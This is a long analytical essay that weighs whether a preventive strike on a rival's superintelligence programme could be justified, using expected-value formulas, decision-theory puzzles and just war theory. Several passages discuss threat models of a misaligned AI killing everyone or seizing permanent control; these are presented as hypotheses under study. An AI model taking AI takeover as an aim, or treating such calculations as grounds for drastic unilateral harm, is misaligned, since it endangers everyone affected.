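People who say nuclear war is better than extinction often compare a world after a war with a world after a misaligned superintelligence. Unless the war ended technological progress for good, the survivors could eventually build the same superintelligence. The war would then have killed billions without removing the danger.

Suppose, as before, that a superintelligence built in the next few years has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and that a misaligned one would kill everyone. A war delays it by 30 years. If researchers learn nothing useful in that time, the chance is still 20% when the survivors build it. If they learn enough to halve the chance, the war has lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. That reduction has to outweigh the deaths in the war, and it is much smaller than the difference between survival and extinction.

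The war could also make safety research harder by killing many of the people who do it and destroying the universities and companies that employ them. Survivors might be more careful with AGI because they remember the danger that led to the war, or they might see it as the quickest way to rebuild or as protection against the next attack.

A limited war would kill fewer people but would probably delay AGI less, because most of the world's engineers, chips and copies of AI models would survive it. A war that delayed AI for generations would have to destroy much of the world's industry, so proponents who claim such a long delay must also count the deaths that war would cause.

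Even if extinction is coming anyway, delaying it still has some value, because the people who survive the war get extra years of life and some of them have children. For most people alive today, though, being killed by a war would be no better than being killed by an AI. A war followed by extinction is therefore worse for them than extinction a few decades from now without a war.

### If the war left a worse builder

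A nuclear war between the United States and China would also change who builds AGI. The two leading countries might lose their data centres, their chip suppliers and many of their researchers. The next attempt could come from a country that stayed out of the war, a military government that took power during it, or whichever of the two warring countries recovered first. None of these would necessarily be more careful than today's developers.

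The new builder might be better. A neutral democracy with no close rival might take its time. But war would tend to damage the things that could make AGI safer, such as trust between governments, open scientific exchange and verifiable treaties. States might also release biological weapons in an all-out war, or keep secret programmes afterwards, when defences against disease would be weak.

On Parfit's account, extinction is so bad because the future is lost. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could also lose most of the future's value, so researchers use the term *existential catastrophe* for both extinction and a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. On this reasoning, a nuclear war that made such a dictatorship more likely would do part of the same harm as extinction.

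By Sagan and Turco's numbers, if a war reduced the chance of a good future by just 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss would be a trillion lives, or 200 times the deaths in a war that killed five billion people. Someone who counts future people to justify risking a war has to count this loss as well. It could easily cancel out the benefit of a small reduction in the risk from AI, though it would not make the war as bad as certain extinction.

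Under the rivalry argument, a government attacks to avoid domination by a rival. The war might defeat that purpose by leaving the government too weak to resist a worse rival that built AGI instead.

### If a misaligned AI left people alive

The comparison also assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would cause human extinction, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. They expect a superintelligence with other goals to have uses for the land, energy and materials that people need to live. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has replied that keeping people alive might use very little of such an AI's resources, so even slight concern for them could be enough for it to do so. Nobody knows whether an AI would have that concern, or what kind of life it would allow people.

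Misaligned AI could also cause a disaster that people could stop. A dangerous system that was not much more capable than its developers might kill thousands or millions of people before they shut it down. That would be terrible, but less so than the larger wars in Xia and colleagues' table, and it might persuade governments to take more care with the next system.

The hardest case to rank is an AI that takes control permanently but lets most people live. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, this could be much better than a war in which billions of them starve. For someone who follows Parfit, it could be nearly as bad as extinction, because humanity would never again decide its own future. People who agree that extinction is worse than nuclear war could therefore disagree about whether preventing an AI takeover would justify a war.

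How bad extinction by AI would be also depends on what the AI would do with the future. Parfit's second group valued science, art and moral progress, and a superintelligence might continue at least the science. If it were conscious and its life went well, a classical utilitarian might count its happiness too. But the people most worried about AI usually expect it to pursue something worthless. In that case, extinction by AI could be even worse than extinction by nuclear war. After the war, another intelligent species might evolve during the billion years Parfit mentioned, but a superintelligence might still be there to prevent that.

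## The expected-value argument worked through with numbers

A government that considers extinction far worse than nuclear war still needs several other premises before it can conclude that it should attack. Written out in order, the extinction argument is:

1. The rival will soon build a superintelligence unless somebody stops it.
2. That superintelligence is likely to be misaligned, and a misaligned one would kill everyone.
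3. Extinction would be much worse than a nuclear war that left survivors.
4. An attack has a good chance of stopping the rival for a while.
5. People would use the delay to make superintelligence safer.
6. The risk that the attack causes a nuclear war is low enough to accept.
7. No other option, such as racing or an agreement, would be better.
8. A government should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

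The calculation below assumes the eighth premise, although people disagree about whether leaders should act on expected values when the probabilities are guesses.

### The formula

Let extinction be worth 0 and a good future 1. The calculation needs six more numbers, and the values in this table are only illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m | Chance that the rival's AI is misaligned and kills everyone | varies |
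| r | Value of the future under the rival's aligned AI | 0.8 |
| s | Chance that a strike succeeds, if it causes no nuclear war | 0.5 |
| n | Chance that a strike causes a nuclear war | 0.2 |
| w | Value of the future after a nuclear war | 0.4 |
| g | Value of the future after a successful strike | 0.5 |

There is no scientific way to determine m, so people in the industry give personal estimates that they call "p(doom)" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). The value of s is generous if Mazarr is right that neither superpower could hit enough of the other's AI sites without nuclear weapons.

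There is a better argument for setting r well above zero. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a model in which defeat by a rival state is as bad as nuclear war or takeover by misaligned AI. The paper concedes that this is probably unrealistic, because states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs.

If the government waits, the rival builds its AI. Everyone dies with probability m, and otherwise the future is worth r. Waiting is therefore worth

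X = (1 − m)r.

If the government strikes, there is a nuclear war with probability n, and the future is worth w. Without a war, a successful strike leads to a future worth g, and a failed one leaves the government where it would have been if it had waited. Striking is therefore worth

nw + (1 − n)[sg + (1 − s)X].

With the values in the table, that comes to 0.28 + 0.4X.

Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky might set m at 0.95. Waiting is then worth 0.04 and striking about 0.30. At m = 0.1, waiting is worth 0.72 and striking about 0.57. The two options are equally good when m is about 0.42. A government could therefore favour a strike without being certain of doom, but it would need to be much more pessimistic than most AI researchers.

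At m = 0.95, these numbers have the strange consequence that a nuclear war improves the expected outcome. The world after a war is worth 0.4, while a strike that causes no war is worth only 0.27 on average, because half of those strikes fail. Raising the chance of war from 20% to 50% would therefore raise the value of striking from 0.296 to 0.335.

This happens whenever m is above about 0.63, because w stays at 0.4 no matter how dangerous superintelligence is. Keeping w fixed assumes that the survivors of the war would either never build superintelligence or make it much safer first. Anyone who uses this calculation to defend a strike at a very high m has to defend that assumption too.

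### Adding the option to race

Suppose the government can also race and has an even chance of winning, and each side's AI has the same probability m of being misaligned. If the government wins and its AI is aligned, the future is worth 1. If the rival wins with an aligned AI, it is worth 0.8. Racing is therefore worth 0.9(1 − m).

| m | Wait | Race | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
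| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Racing is the best option at m = 0.1 and nearly worthless at m = 0.95. Striking is the best of the three options only when m is above about 0.52, so the option to race weakens the case for a strike.

Racing beats waiting at every value of m below 1 because the danger is the same either way and cancels out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the cancellation effect. It also points out that a racer who fully counts its own losses in a disaster still ignores its rival's equal losses, so their combined loss is twice what the racer counts.

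The advantage of racing disappears if the race makes the AI more dangerous. If m is 0.1 when the government waits and 0.2 when it races, both options are worth 0.72. The government in the opening case is also a year behind, so an even chance of winning is optimistic. If it had only a 20% chance, racing would be worse than waiting once it raised m above about 0.14.

### What the delay achieves

So far, a successful strike has been worth 0.5 however dangerous the rival's AI is. At m = 0.95, the delay must therefore cut the risk of misalignment from 95% to 50% or less. At m = 0.1, even a successful strike leaves the world worse off than waiting, which is worth 0.72. Letting g depend on m is more realistic.

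If the delay makes AI no safer, and the next builder is no better than the rival, then g equals X and a successful strike achieves nothing. Striking is then worth nw + (1 − n)X, which is more than X only if w is greater than X, meaning that nuclear war is better than waiting. If the survivors would go on to build the same dangerous AI in a poorer world, w is below X, and the government should not strike at any level of m.

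Now suppose the delay does help. Let d be the share of the misalignment risk that it removes, so that

g = [1 − (1 − d)m]r.

For example, if m is 0.6 and d is 0.5, the risk falls to 0.3. Suppose also that a nuclear war would bring the same improvement in safety but leave a future only half as good, so w is g/2. With s still at 0.5, striking is worth g/2 + (1 − n)X/2. That is more than X if g is greater than (1 + n)X, which simplifies to

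m > n / (n + d).

The value of r no longer matters, because this version assumes that whoever builds superintelligence after the strike would use it about as well as the rival would. A strike that leads to war is also no longer better than one that doesn't. The table shows how high m must be for striking to beat waiting.

| Chance of nuclear war | Delay removes 10% of the risk | Delay removes 25% | Delay removes 50% |
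|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20% | 9% | 5% |
| 20% | 67% | 44% | 29% |
| 50% | 83% | 67% | 50% |

The top right corner is the best case for proponents of a strike. If the risk of nuclear war is very low and the delay halves the danger from AI, a strike is worthwhile even for someone who thinks there is only a 6% chance of misalignment. A 10% chance of successful sabotage would weaken the case. With a 20% risk of war and a delay that halves the danger, the chance of misalignment needed to justify a strike would rise from 29% to 53%.

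How much a delay improves safety depends on when it comes. In the figures Gan used, once AI has automated programming, a six-month pause removes about a quarter of the danger and a year's pause nearly half. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have an AGI to study. Before that, they don't know exactly what kind of system they will have to make safe.

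In several of Bostrom's scenarios, the danger falls by 5% a year before AGI exists and by nearly half in the 16 months after it arrives. Bostrom chose these rates for illustration, but if they are roughly right, a strike that delayed an unfinished programme by a year would remove only 5% of the danger. If the strike carried a 20% risk of nuclear war, m would have to be above 80% to justify it. A rival that finished its AGI and then paused voluntarily would gain far more safety from the same delay.

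*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also calculates how long people should wait before launching a superintelligence if they want to maximise the remaining lifespans of everyone alive. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If the initial risk is 20%, the best delay is about eight months. If the risk never falls, there is no point in waiting unless people would be better off never launching.

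All these versions assume that the attacker doesn't go on to build an AI that is just as likely to be misaligned. If it does, and wins the race after a successful strike, g is 1 − m. In the original example with m at 0.95, the value of striking then falls from 0.30 to about 0.12, and 0.08 of that 0.12 comes from the possibility of a nuclear war.

### Whose future counts

The original values of r and w are meant to reflect the interests of humanity as a whole. A government that cares only about its own survival and power would choose lower values. Being dominated by a rival might be worth 0.2 to it, even if billions of people would live well under the rival's AI. A nuclear war that destroyed its country might be worth 0.05, even if much of the Southern Hemisphere recovered.

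With those numbers, striking beats waiting even if the rival's AI is certain to be aligned. The table compares the options at m = 0. Each column has its own scale, where 1 is the best outcome for humanity or for the government.

| Option at m = 0 | Value for humanity | Value for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Race with a 50% chance of winning | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Race with a 10% chance of winning | 0.82 | 0.28 |
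| Strike | 0.60 | 0.29 |

The selfish government would rather race than strike unless its chance of winning was below about 11%. It would rather strike than wait as long as the risk of nuclear war was below 50%. For humanity, the strike would be the worst option in the table, because it would risk a nuclear war to stop an AI that was going to work properly.

These numbers represent the rivalry argument, which does not depend on fear of extinction. A government could therefore act on these values while using the extinction argument in public.

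An even more extreme government might see conquest as no better than extinction. Katzke and Futerman point out that human extinction is also a worst case on the "realist" view in international relations, which holds that states try above all to survive. If conquest is equally bad, r is 0. Waiting then has no value whatever m is, so better alignment research in the rival's laboratories would not make a strike less attractive.

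*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a related conclusion about launching AGI. Its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and argues that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Safety techniques could persuade such actors to launch sooner, so they may not always reduce the risk of extinction.

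The interests of people alive today also differ from those of future generations. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence, but would have about 1,400 if an aligned superintelligence stopped ageing. Under these assumptions, launching a superintelligence would increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

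On those assumptions, a strike that prevented superintelligence forever would be bad for people alive today even at m = 0.95. A 5% chance of living 1,400 years averages 70 years, compared with 40 if nobody ever builds superintelligence. This assumes that the rival would share its medicine with the rest of the world. If an aligned superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, launching it would be worthwhile only if m was below 0.33.

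Few people would accept a 95% chance of death for a small chance of a very long life. Bostrom also tries a version in which extra years are worth less the more of them a person already has, and years in the distant future count for less. In that version, a constant risk of 50% is acceptable but 80% is too high. Bostrom leaves future generations out of these calculations. Counting them, as Parfit did, would make a long delay much easier to justify.

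### What the calculation leaves out

In this model, a failed strike does no harm unless it starts a nuclear war. In reality, the victim could retaliate with conventional weapons, cyberattacks or a blockade, and a long conventional war could kill millions of people. The attack could also end any cooperation on safety.

These harms matter most where the case for striking otherwise looks good. With a 2.5% risk of nuclear war, a delay that halves the danger, and m = 0.1, waiting is worth 0.72 and striking about 0.73. If anger and secrecy after the attack made the next superintelligence just two percentage points more likely to be misaligned, the strike would do more harm than good.

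The formula also assumes that the rival is about to build a superintelligence. Suppose a world where nobody is close to building one is worth 0.9. Striking a harmless programme would gain nothing and still carry a 20% risk of nuclear war, which would lower that value to 0.80. In the original example at m = 0.95, striking a real programme gains about 0.26, so a strike is worthwhile if more than 28% of alarms about such programmes are real. At m = 0.5, the gain is only 0.04, and at least 71% of alarms would have to be real. In the earlier example with fairly good spies, about a third of alarms were real.

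The argument also leaves out that the rival can do the same calculation. If it expected an attack, it could spread out its computers and put its nuclear forces on alert. Suppose this reduced the chance of a successful strike from 50% to 10% and raised the chance of nuclear war from 20% to 50%. With a delay that halves the danger, the threshold for m would then rise from 29% to about 63%. The rival might also decide to attack first, which made the race less stable in Root's model.

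Roussel and colleagues model both states' decisions together, but each state can only race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. Losing control of AI harms both states by an amount C, and a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. For two equally capable states that face little technological uncertainty, the formulas imply that both will race if C is below about 1.6. If C is above about 8.9, each will pause even if the other races. Between those values, each will pause if it expects the other to.

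On the scale used in this section, C is r/(1 − r). If r is 0.8, C is 4, so two governments that took humanity's point of view could both pause if they trusted each other. If r is 0.2, C is 0.25, and two selfish governments would race. The model covers a single decision, and its race ends when one state builds a superintelligence.

The comparison between waiting, racing and striking also omits the option of both sides stopping. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* compares that option with building superintelligence while the other side holds back. If extinction is nine times as bad as victory is good, building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below 10%. This threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a state that is sure its rival has stopped has no reason to fear losing.

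Those proportions imply a value of 0.9 for a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. At m = 0.95, a strike is worth 0.30, so trying to reach a lasting agreement would be better if it had more than about a 30% chance of success, even if the rival went ahead whenever the attempt failed.

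## Acting on uncertain estimates of very large stakes

A government deciding whether to attack a nuclear power may have good reasons not to choose the option with the highest expected value, even if its arithmetic is right. Choosing that way clearly makes sense for an insurance company, which places thousands of similar bets at known odds. The government would bet once, at guessed odds, with the survival of humanity among the stakes.

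### When tiny probabilities decide everything

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a robber who has forgotten his gun and instead offers his victim, Blaise Pascal, a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the robber will use magical powers to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal values the wallet's contents at one happy day, and he thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the robber has such powers and will keep his promise. The deal therefore gives him an expected 100 happy days in return for one, so he hands over the wallet.

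Philosophers call this way of choosing *fanaticism*. A fanatical theory implies that for any guaranteed good, however large, a tiny chance of a big enough prize is better. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and, without promising anything magical, appeals to the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect humanity's long-term future.

An attack on a rival's AI programme can look attractive for the same reason. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that the rival's AI would kill everyone, a 10% chance that an attack would stop the programme for a while, and that the delay would remove 5% of the danger. If the attack also has a 20% risk of starting a nuclear war, the chance that it saves humanity is about 1 in 5,000. Using Sagan and Turco's figure of a quadrillion future lives, the attack would save an expected 200 billion lives. If a nuclear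 war would kill five billion people, the attack would cause an expected one billion deaths. The expected number of lives saved is 200 times the expected number lost, even though the attack would almost certainly achieve nothing.

But the attack could also harm the long future. If a war did the 0.1 percentage points of lasting damage supposed earlier, the 20% risk of war would cancel the whole benefit. Pascal's original wager, that people should believe in God because heaven is infinitely good, has a similar flaw. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that many religions promise eternal bliss to their own believers, so the size of the prize doesn't help anyone choose between them. A government can't know whether a war would do 0.1 points of lasting damage or 0.05, yet with stakes this large, its decision to attack could depend on which figure is right.

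Refusing to gamble on small chances is harder than it sounds. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks worth taking, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working.

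Someone who wants to avoid this has to refuse a swap at some point, and so let a tiny extra risk outweigh any gain, however large. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that do this timid, and theories that accept every swap reckless. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that fanaticism is more plausible than the alternatives. People's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Some theories avoid fanaticism by capping how much an outcome can be worth, but then the value of saving a life depends on how close the world already is to the cap. Harris explains in *Summary* that today's decisions could then depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

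Wilkinson also answers the philosopher Bradley Monton, who objects that maximising expected value works only over many bets, and people live only once. Wilkinson replies that countless people make separate moral decisions, so across all of them even long shots eventually succeed. This reply works better for charitable donations than for nuclear war. If a donor loses $2,000 on a long shot, everybody else can still try, but a government that loses its bet could destroy the countries that would have made the other bets.

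Most proponents of an attack don't need to defend fanaticism, because they think the probability of catastrophe is high. Yudkowsky, whom Bostrom credits with naming Pascal's mugging, considers extinction close to certain. The reference entry *Pascal's mugging* warns that people sometimes misapply the term to anything with high stakes, whatever the probability. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that the worry shouldn't apply to any risk above one in a million. Nobody thinks airline pilots are irrational to train for engine failures, though these cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million.

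The relevant probability is the chance that the attack prevents extinction, which is lower than the chance of extinction. It is about 19% for someone who puts the risk of misalignment at 95%, gives the attack an even chance of success and expects the delay to halve the danger. Even a chance of 1 in 5,000 is far above one in a million. The objection therefore applies to people who say that any chance of preventing extinction would justify a war, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky.

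### Estimates that rest on little evidence

A high probability estimate can rest on little evidence. In a comment on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, one reader suggests that the problem with Pascal's mugging is that the probabilities are more or less made up. An estimated one-in-a-trillion chance of averting an asteroid impact could be trustworthy if it came from long astronomical observation. By that standard, an estimated 95% chance of extinction from AI could deserve less trust than a much smaller risk that scientists have measured.

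In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, argues that we should treat uncertain estimates of how much good an action would do the way most people treat restaurant reviews. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars more than one with three reviews averaging 5, because they assume that a new restaurant is probably about average until there is enough evidence that it isn't.

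Dario Amodei, now of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Suppose experience suggests that the value of an action follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new estimate puts the value of some action at X, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of e. The adjusted value is

X / (1 + e²).

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5, and with an error of 10 it shrinks to about 0.1. If the error always equals the estimate, the adjusted value is X / (1 + X²). An estimate of 1 then becomes 0.5 and an estimate of 100 becomes about 0.01, so more extravagant claims should count for less.

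We can apply this to the earlier calculation, in which a strike gained about 0.26 at a 95% risk of misalignment, on a scale where a good future is worth 1. Suppose the government starts by assuming, based on history, that starting a war usually does about 0.01 of harm on that scale, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the error in the 0.26 estimate is as large as the estimate itself, the adjusted value of the strike is still about −0.01, almost the same as the government's starting assumption.

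The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on Karnofsky's post, agreed that people should adjust rough estimates but argued that a bell curve is the wrong shape for cases like Pascal's mugging. In the example of the strike, the curve makes a gain of 0.26 practically impossible from the start, and it would do the same for a war that destroyed civilisation.

Evidence can matter more under a different starting assumption. Suppose 1 in 100 alarms about a dangerous AI programme is real, and that a strike gains 0.26 if the alarm is real and loses 0.10 if it is false. The government should then strike only if its evidence is about 40 times as likely to appear when an alarm is real as when it is false. Very good intelligence might meet this demanding standard.

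The lesson of ordinary experience also depends on which cases one counts as relevant. The record is reassuring if the comparison is with earlier technologies that people feared would end the world, since none has, but much worse if it is with what happened to other species when humans arrived. Karnofsky admits that people can reasonably disagree about the right comparison.

He gives two rules of thumb that don't require a formula. One is to put more weight on a conclusion when several unrelated lines of analysis support it. Forecasts of AI catastrophe probably offer less independent support than their number suggests, because many forecasters have read the same arguments. The other is "The more action is asked of me, the more evidence I require." An estimated 10% chance of catastrophe could be a good reason to fund safety research but far too weak a reason to bomb another country.

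Comparing several options creates a further bias. As *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains, the option with the highest estimate will usually turn out worse than predicted, even if the estimates are unbiased, because an error in its favour often helped put it on top. If four options are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the one that looks best will on average look about 1 better than it is. A government that compares waiting, racing, attacking and negotiating should therefore be most suspicious of the top option when its estimate is especially rough. The estimate for an attack would probably be the roughest of the four.

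### When any of several states could attack

The same bias can arise between governments. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members can each take some action alone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each acts on its own estimate of whether the action would do good. The member that most overestimates the benefits is then the one that acts.

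Suppose five states could each attack a sixth state's AI programme. The attack would do harm, with a true value of −1, and each state's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Their estimates might be −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.3 and +0.4. The four states with negative estimates correctly conclude that an attack would be a mistake, but the fifth attacks because its estimate is positive.

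Each of the five states has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the attack would do good, and so an 84% chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42%, which leaves a 58% chance that at least one attacks. The table compares this with other ways of deciding, and with a case in which the attack really would do good.

| Who decides | Chance of attack if its true value is −1 | Chance of attack if its true value is +1 |
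|---|---|---|
| One state, with no others able to attack | 16% | 84% |
| Any of five states | 58% | Almost 100% |
| Any of five states, if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 97% |
| The average of the five estimates | 1% | 99% |

If the states voted or pooled their estimates, they would prevent nearly all the mistaken attacks and very few of the justified ones. If they can't consult each other, each can still require a larger expected benefit before acting. Bostrom and colleagues call the general idea a principle of conformity. Under this principle, a government can keep its own opinion about the danger but shouldn't act on that opinion alone.

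One of their historical examples concerns fear of a rival's weapon. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a very powerful chain reaction, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

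The five-state example assumes that the governments' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same faulty intelligence report, they would tend to make the same mistake, and a vote would do little to correct it. The example also assumes that the governments care about the common good. A state that wanted to cripple a competitor might attack even if it knew the world would be worse off.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act alone have often been right. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who championed handwashing in hospitals, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. But neither case is much of a precedent for starting a war, because doctors could have stopped washing their hands if Semmelweis had been wrong, and Petrov's decision helped avoid a nuclear attack.

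Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks institutions usually keep the curse under control. For example, a single city is unlikely to start cooling the planet over everyone else's objections, because countries have long experience of negotiating about shared problems. Armstrong expects the curse to be most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and thinks future AI is all three.

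Proponents of an attack can reply that the same argument applies to building a superintelligence. If five states could each build one, the state that most underestimates the danger is likely to build it first, and with the same numbers there is a 58% chance that at least one goes ahead when it shouldn't. They could say an attack would only correct that mistake. This is a fair reply, but the attacker would have to judge the danger better than the builder does, and it may simply be the most frightened of the governments that could have acted.

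### Firm rules and the risk of doing nothing

Leaders and their advisers have often felt sure about threats that turned out not to exist, as with Iraq's weapons programmes in 2003. A firm rule against starting wars protects people from this mistake because it applies however confident a leader feels. It also protects leaders from manipulation. If a government will act on any small chance of a large enough disaster, officials or allies who want a war can make their case by describing a larger disaster instead of finding better evidence.

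Whether a rule does better than case-by-case judgement depends partly on how often leaders are right when they feel confident. In the earlier calculation, which assumed a 50% risk of misalignment, a strike gained 0.04 if the rival was about to build a superintelligence and lost 0.10 if it wasn't. A leader who is 95% sure would expect to gain about 0.03 by striking. But if leaders who feel 95% sure are right only 60% of the time, they will lose about 0.02 on average by striking.

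At a 95% risk of misalignment, the same leaders would do better to strike, since 60% is well above the 28% needed. The case for a rule is therefore weakest for someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger. But leaders can also be overconfident in their estimate of the misalignment risk, which is much harder to check than whether a rival has a secret data centre.

A rule also affects how other states behave. *Rule consequentialists* judge an action by whether it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. A rule that let any government attack when it calculated that it should would apply to Beijing as well as Washington, and each would have to fear that the other might decide to attack. A rule against such attacks would make states' behaviour easier to predict, although it would not protect anyone from a government that ignored it.

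The best reply is that doing nothing is also a gamble on an uncertain estimate. A government that never attacks is assuming that the rival's AI is safe enough, or that somebody will find another way to stop it. If it is wrong, following the rule could lead to everyone's death. Building a superintelligence is itself a drastic step, so anyone who demands strong evidence before one should demand it from the builder first.

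That reply shows that waiting isn't automatically the cautious choice, but waiting still leaves a government more options than attacking does. A government that waits can attack next month if better evidence appears and the rival hasn't finished, but it can't undo a nuclear war once it has started one. This advantage shrinks as the rival gets closer to superintelligence, and it disappears if the final stage is too fast for anyone to react.

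A less rigid rule could allow an attack only when several governments with different interests have examined the evidence and agreed. Yudkowsky's imagined coalition of Britain, the United States and China comes closer to this than an American strike on China would, because China and the United States are unlikely to have the same motives for exaggerating the danger. Bostrom and colleagues also raise the possibility of giving everyone affected a vote. Here, that would include every country that a nuclear famine could reach.

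## The ethics and law of preventive attack

Even if several governments agreed on an attack, it could be wrong or illegal. People have argued for centuries about when a state may go to war, mostly within *just war theory*, a body of Christian and later secular thought that international law has partly absorbed. Pope Leo XIV has warned that people too often use the theory to justify any kind of war, and that modern weapons and AI may have made it outdated. Stimson (2026) replied in *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory* that the theory, properly understood, restrains war.

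### Four conditions for a just attack

The first condition is a *just cause*. Almost everyone except pacifists accepts defence against armed aggression as one, but a rival that trains an AI hasn't attacked anybody. The attacker has to argue that preventing a future harm also counts as defence.

War must also be a *last resort*. In the opening case, sanctions have only slowed the rival and several rounds of talks have failed. But a government that has never offered to halt its own programme under inspection can't say it has tried everything.

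*Proportionality* means that the expected harm, including deaths in countries not involved in the dispute, must not be excessive compared with the good the attack is likely to do. The earlier figures were a 20% risk of nuclear war, an even chance of success and a delay that halves the danger. With those figures, the strike has a 10% chance of preventing extinction if the risk of misalignment is 50%, but only a 1% chance if the risk is 5%. Someone who accepts Parfit's ranking might find the strike proportionate even at 5%, but most other people would not.

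The last condition is the protection of civilians. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers (2026) applied it to Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. An object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. They found no public evidence that the Gulf sites met this test, and concluded that the strikes were probably war crimes. American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran in response. Moffet and Travers had too little information to judge those strikes, but thought they might be unlawful too.

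A private company's AGI project could fail the same test, because a half-trained model contributes nothing to military action. The attacker would have a better case if the rival's armed forces had a contract to use the finished system, since an object's intended purpose can make it a lawful target. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) accepts that commercial data centres may sometimes be lawful targets if they support military AI.

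A data centre that trains AI might also hold patient records and the software that runs a city's water supply, and a missile can't destroy only one customer's servers. A fire at a French data centre in 2021 took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. A site that only trained AI would pose less of a problem, but it would still have civilian staff. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that civilians can lose their protection if they take a direct part in hostilities. An engineer who keeps a training run going in peacetime probably isn't taking a direct part in hostilities.

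### Why most just-war theorists reject preventive war

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the best-known modern account of just war theory, allows a state to attack first if an enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing for it, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. Walzer thought Israel met these conditions in June 1967. But he rejected war against a danger that was still only a prospect, because the attacker would be killing soldiers engaged in "entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities".

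In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan begins by questioning this view. He argues that all defence is preventive in a sense, since nobody can defend themselves against harm they have already suffered. An attack in progress may matter mainly because it is good evidence of more harm to come.

McMahan imagines that an illness will soon leave you temporarily paralysed. An old enemy tells you he will kill you once you are paralysed, and you find detailed plans in his diary. The police believe him when he says you are delusional, and you have nowhere else to go. Killing him now seems justified, even though no attack is imminent.

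In another of McMahan's examples, a five-year-old boy has a combination of genes that gives him a more than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer. It might be right to lock him up for life, but it would also be unjust to him. Although the evidence against him is excellent, he has done nothing wrong, so he isn't morally *liable* to the harm, meaning that he hasn't lost his right not to suffer it. Society would owe him compensation and as normal a life as possible.

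McMahan thinks most people who would die in a preventive war are in the boy's position. If a government is secretly planning aggression, its soldiers may not know, and some will have left the army before the war begins. The planners bear more responsibility, but an attacker can rarely hit them. Similarly, the guards and electricians hit by a strike on a data centre would have much less responsibility for the AI than the ministers and executives who ordered its development. If the strike led to nuclear war, nearly all the dead would have no responsibility at all.

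McMahan concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but almost never in practice, largely because the evidence is rarely good enough. He suggests looking through last year's newspapers and counting how many predictions about states' behaviour came true. Dipert, in *Preventive War*, defends some preventive wars more openly, but also thinks most of our intuitions against them come from doubts about evidence.

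The legal philosopher David Luban objects to preventive war mainly because of its consequences. If any state were allowed to attack a rival before it became dangerous, war would be too frequent and routine. India and Pakistan, for example, could each always cite something the other was building as a reason to attack.

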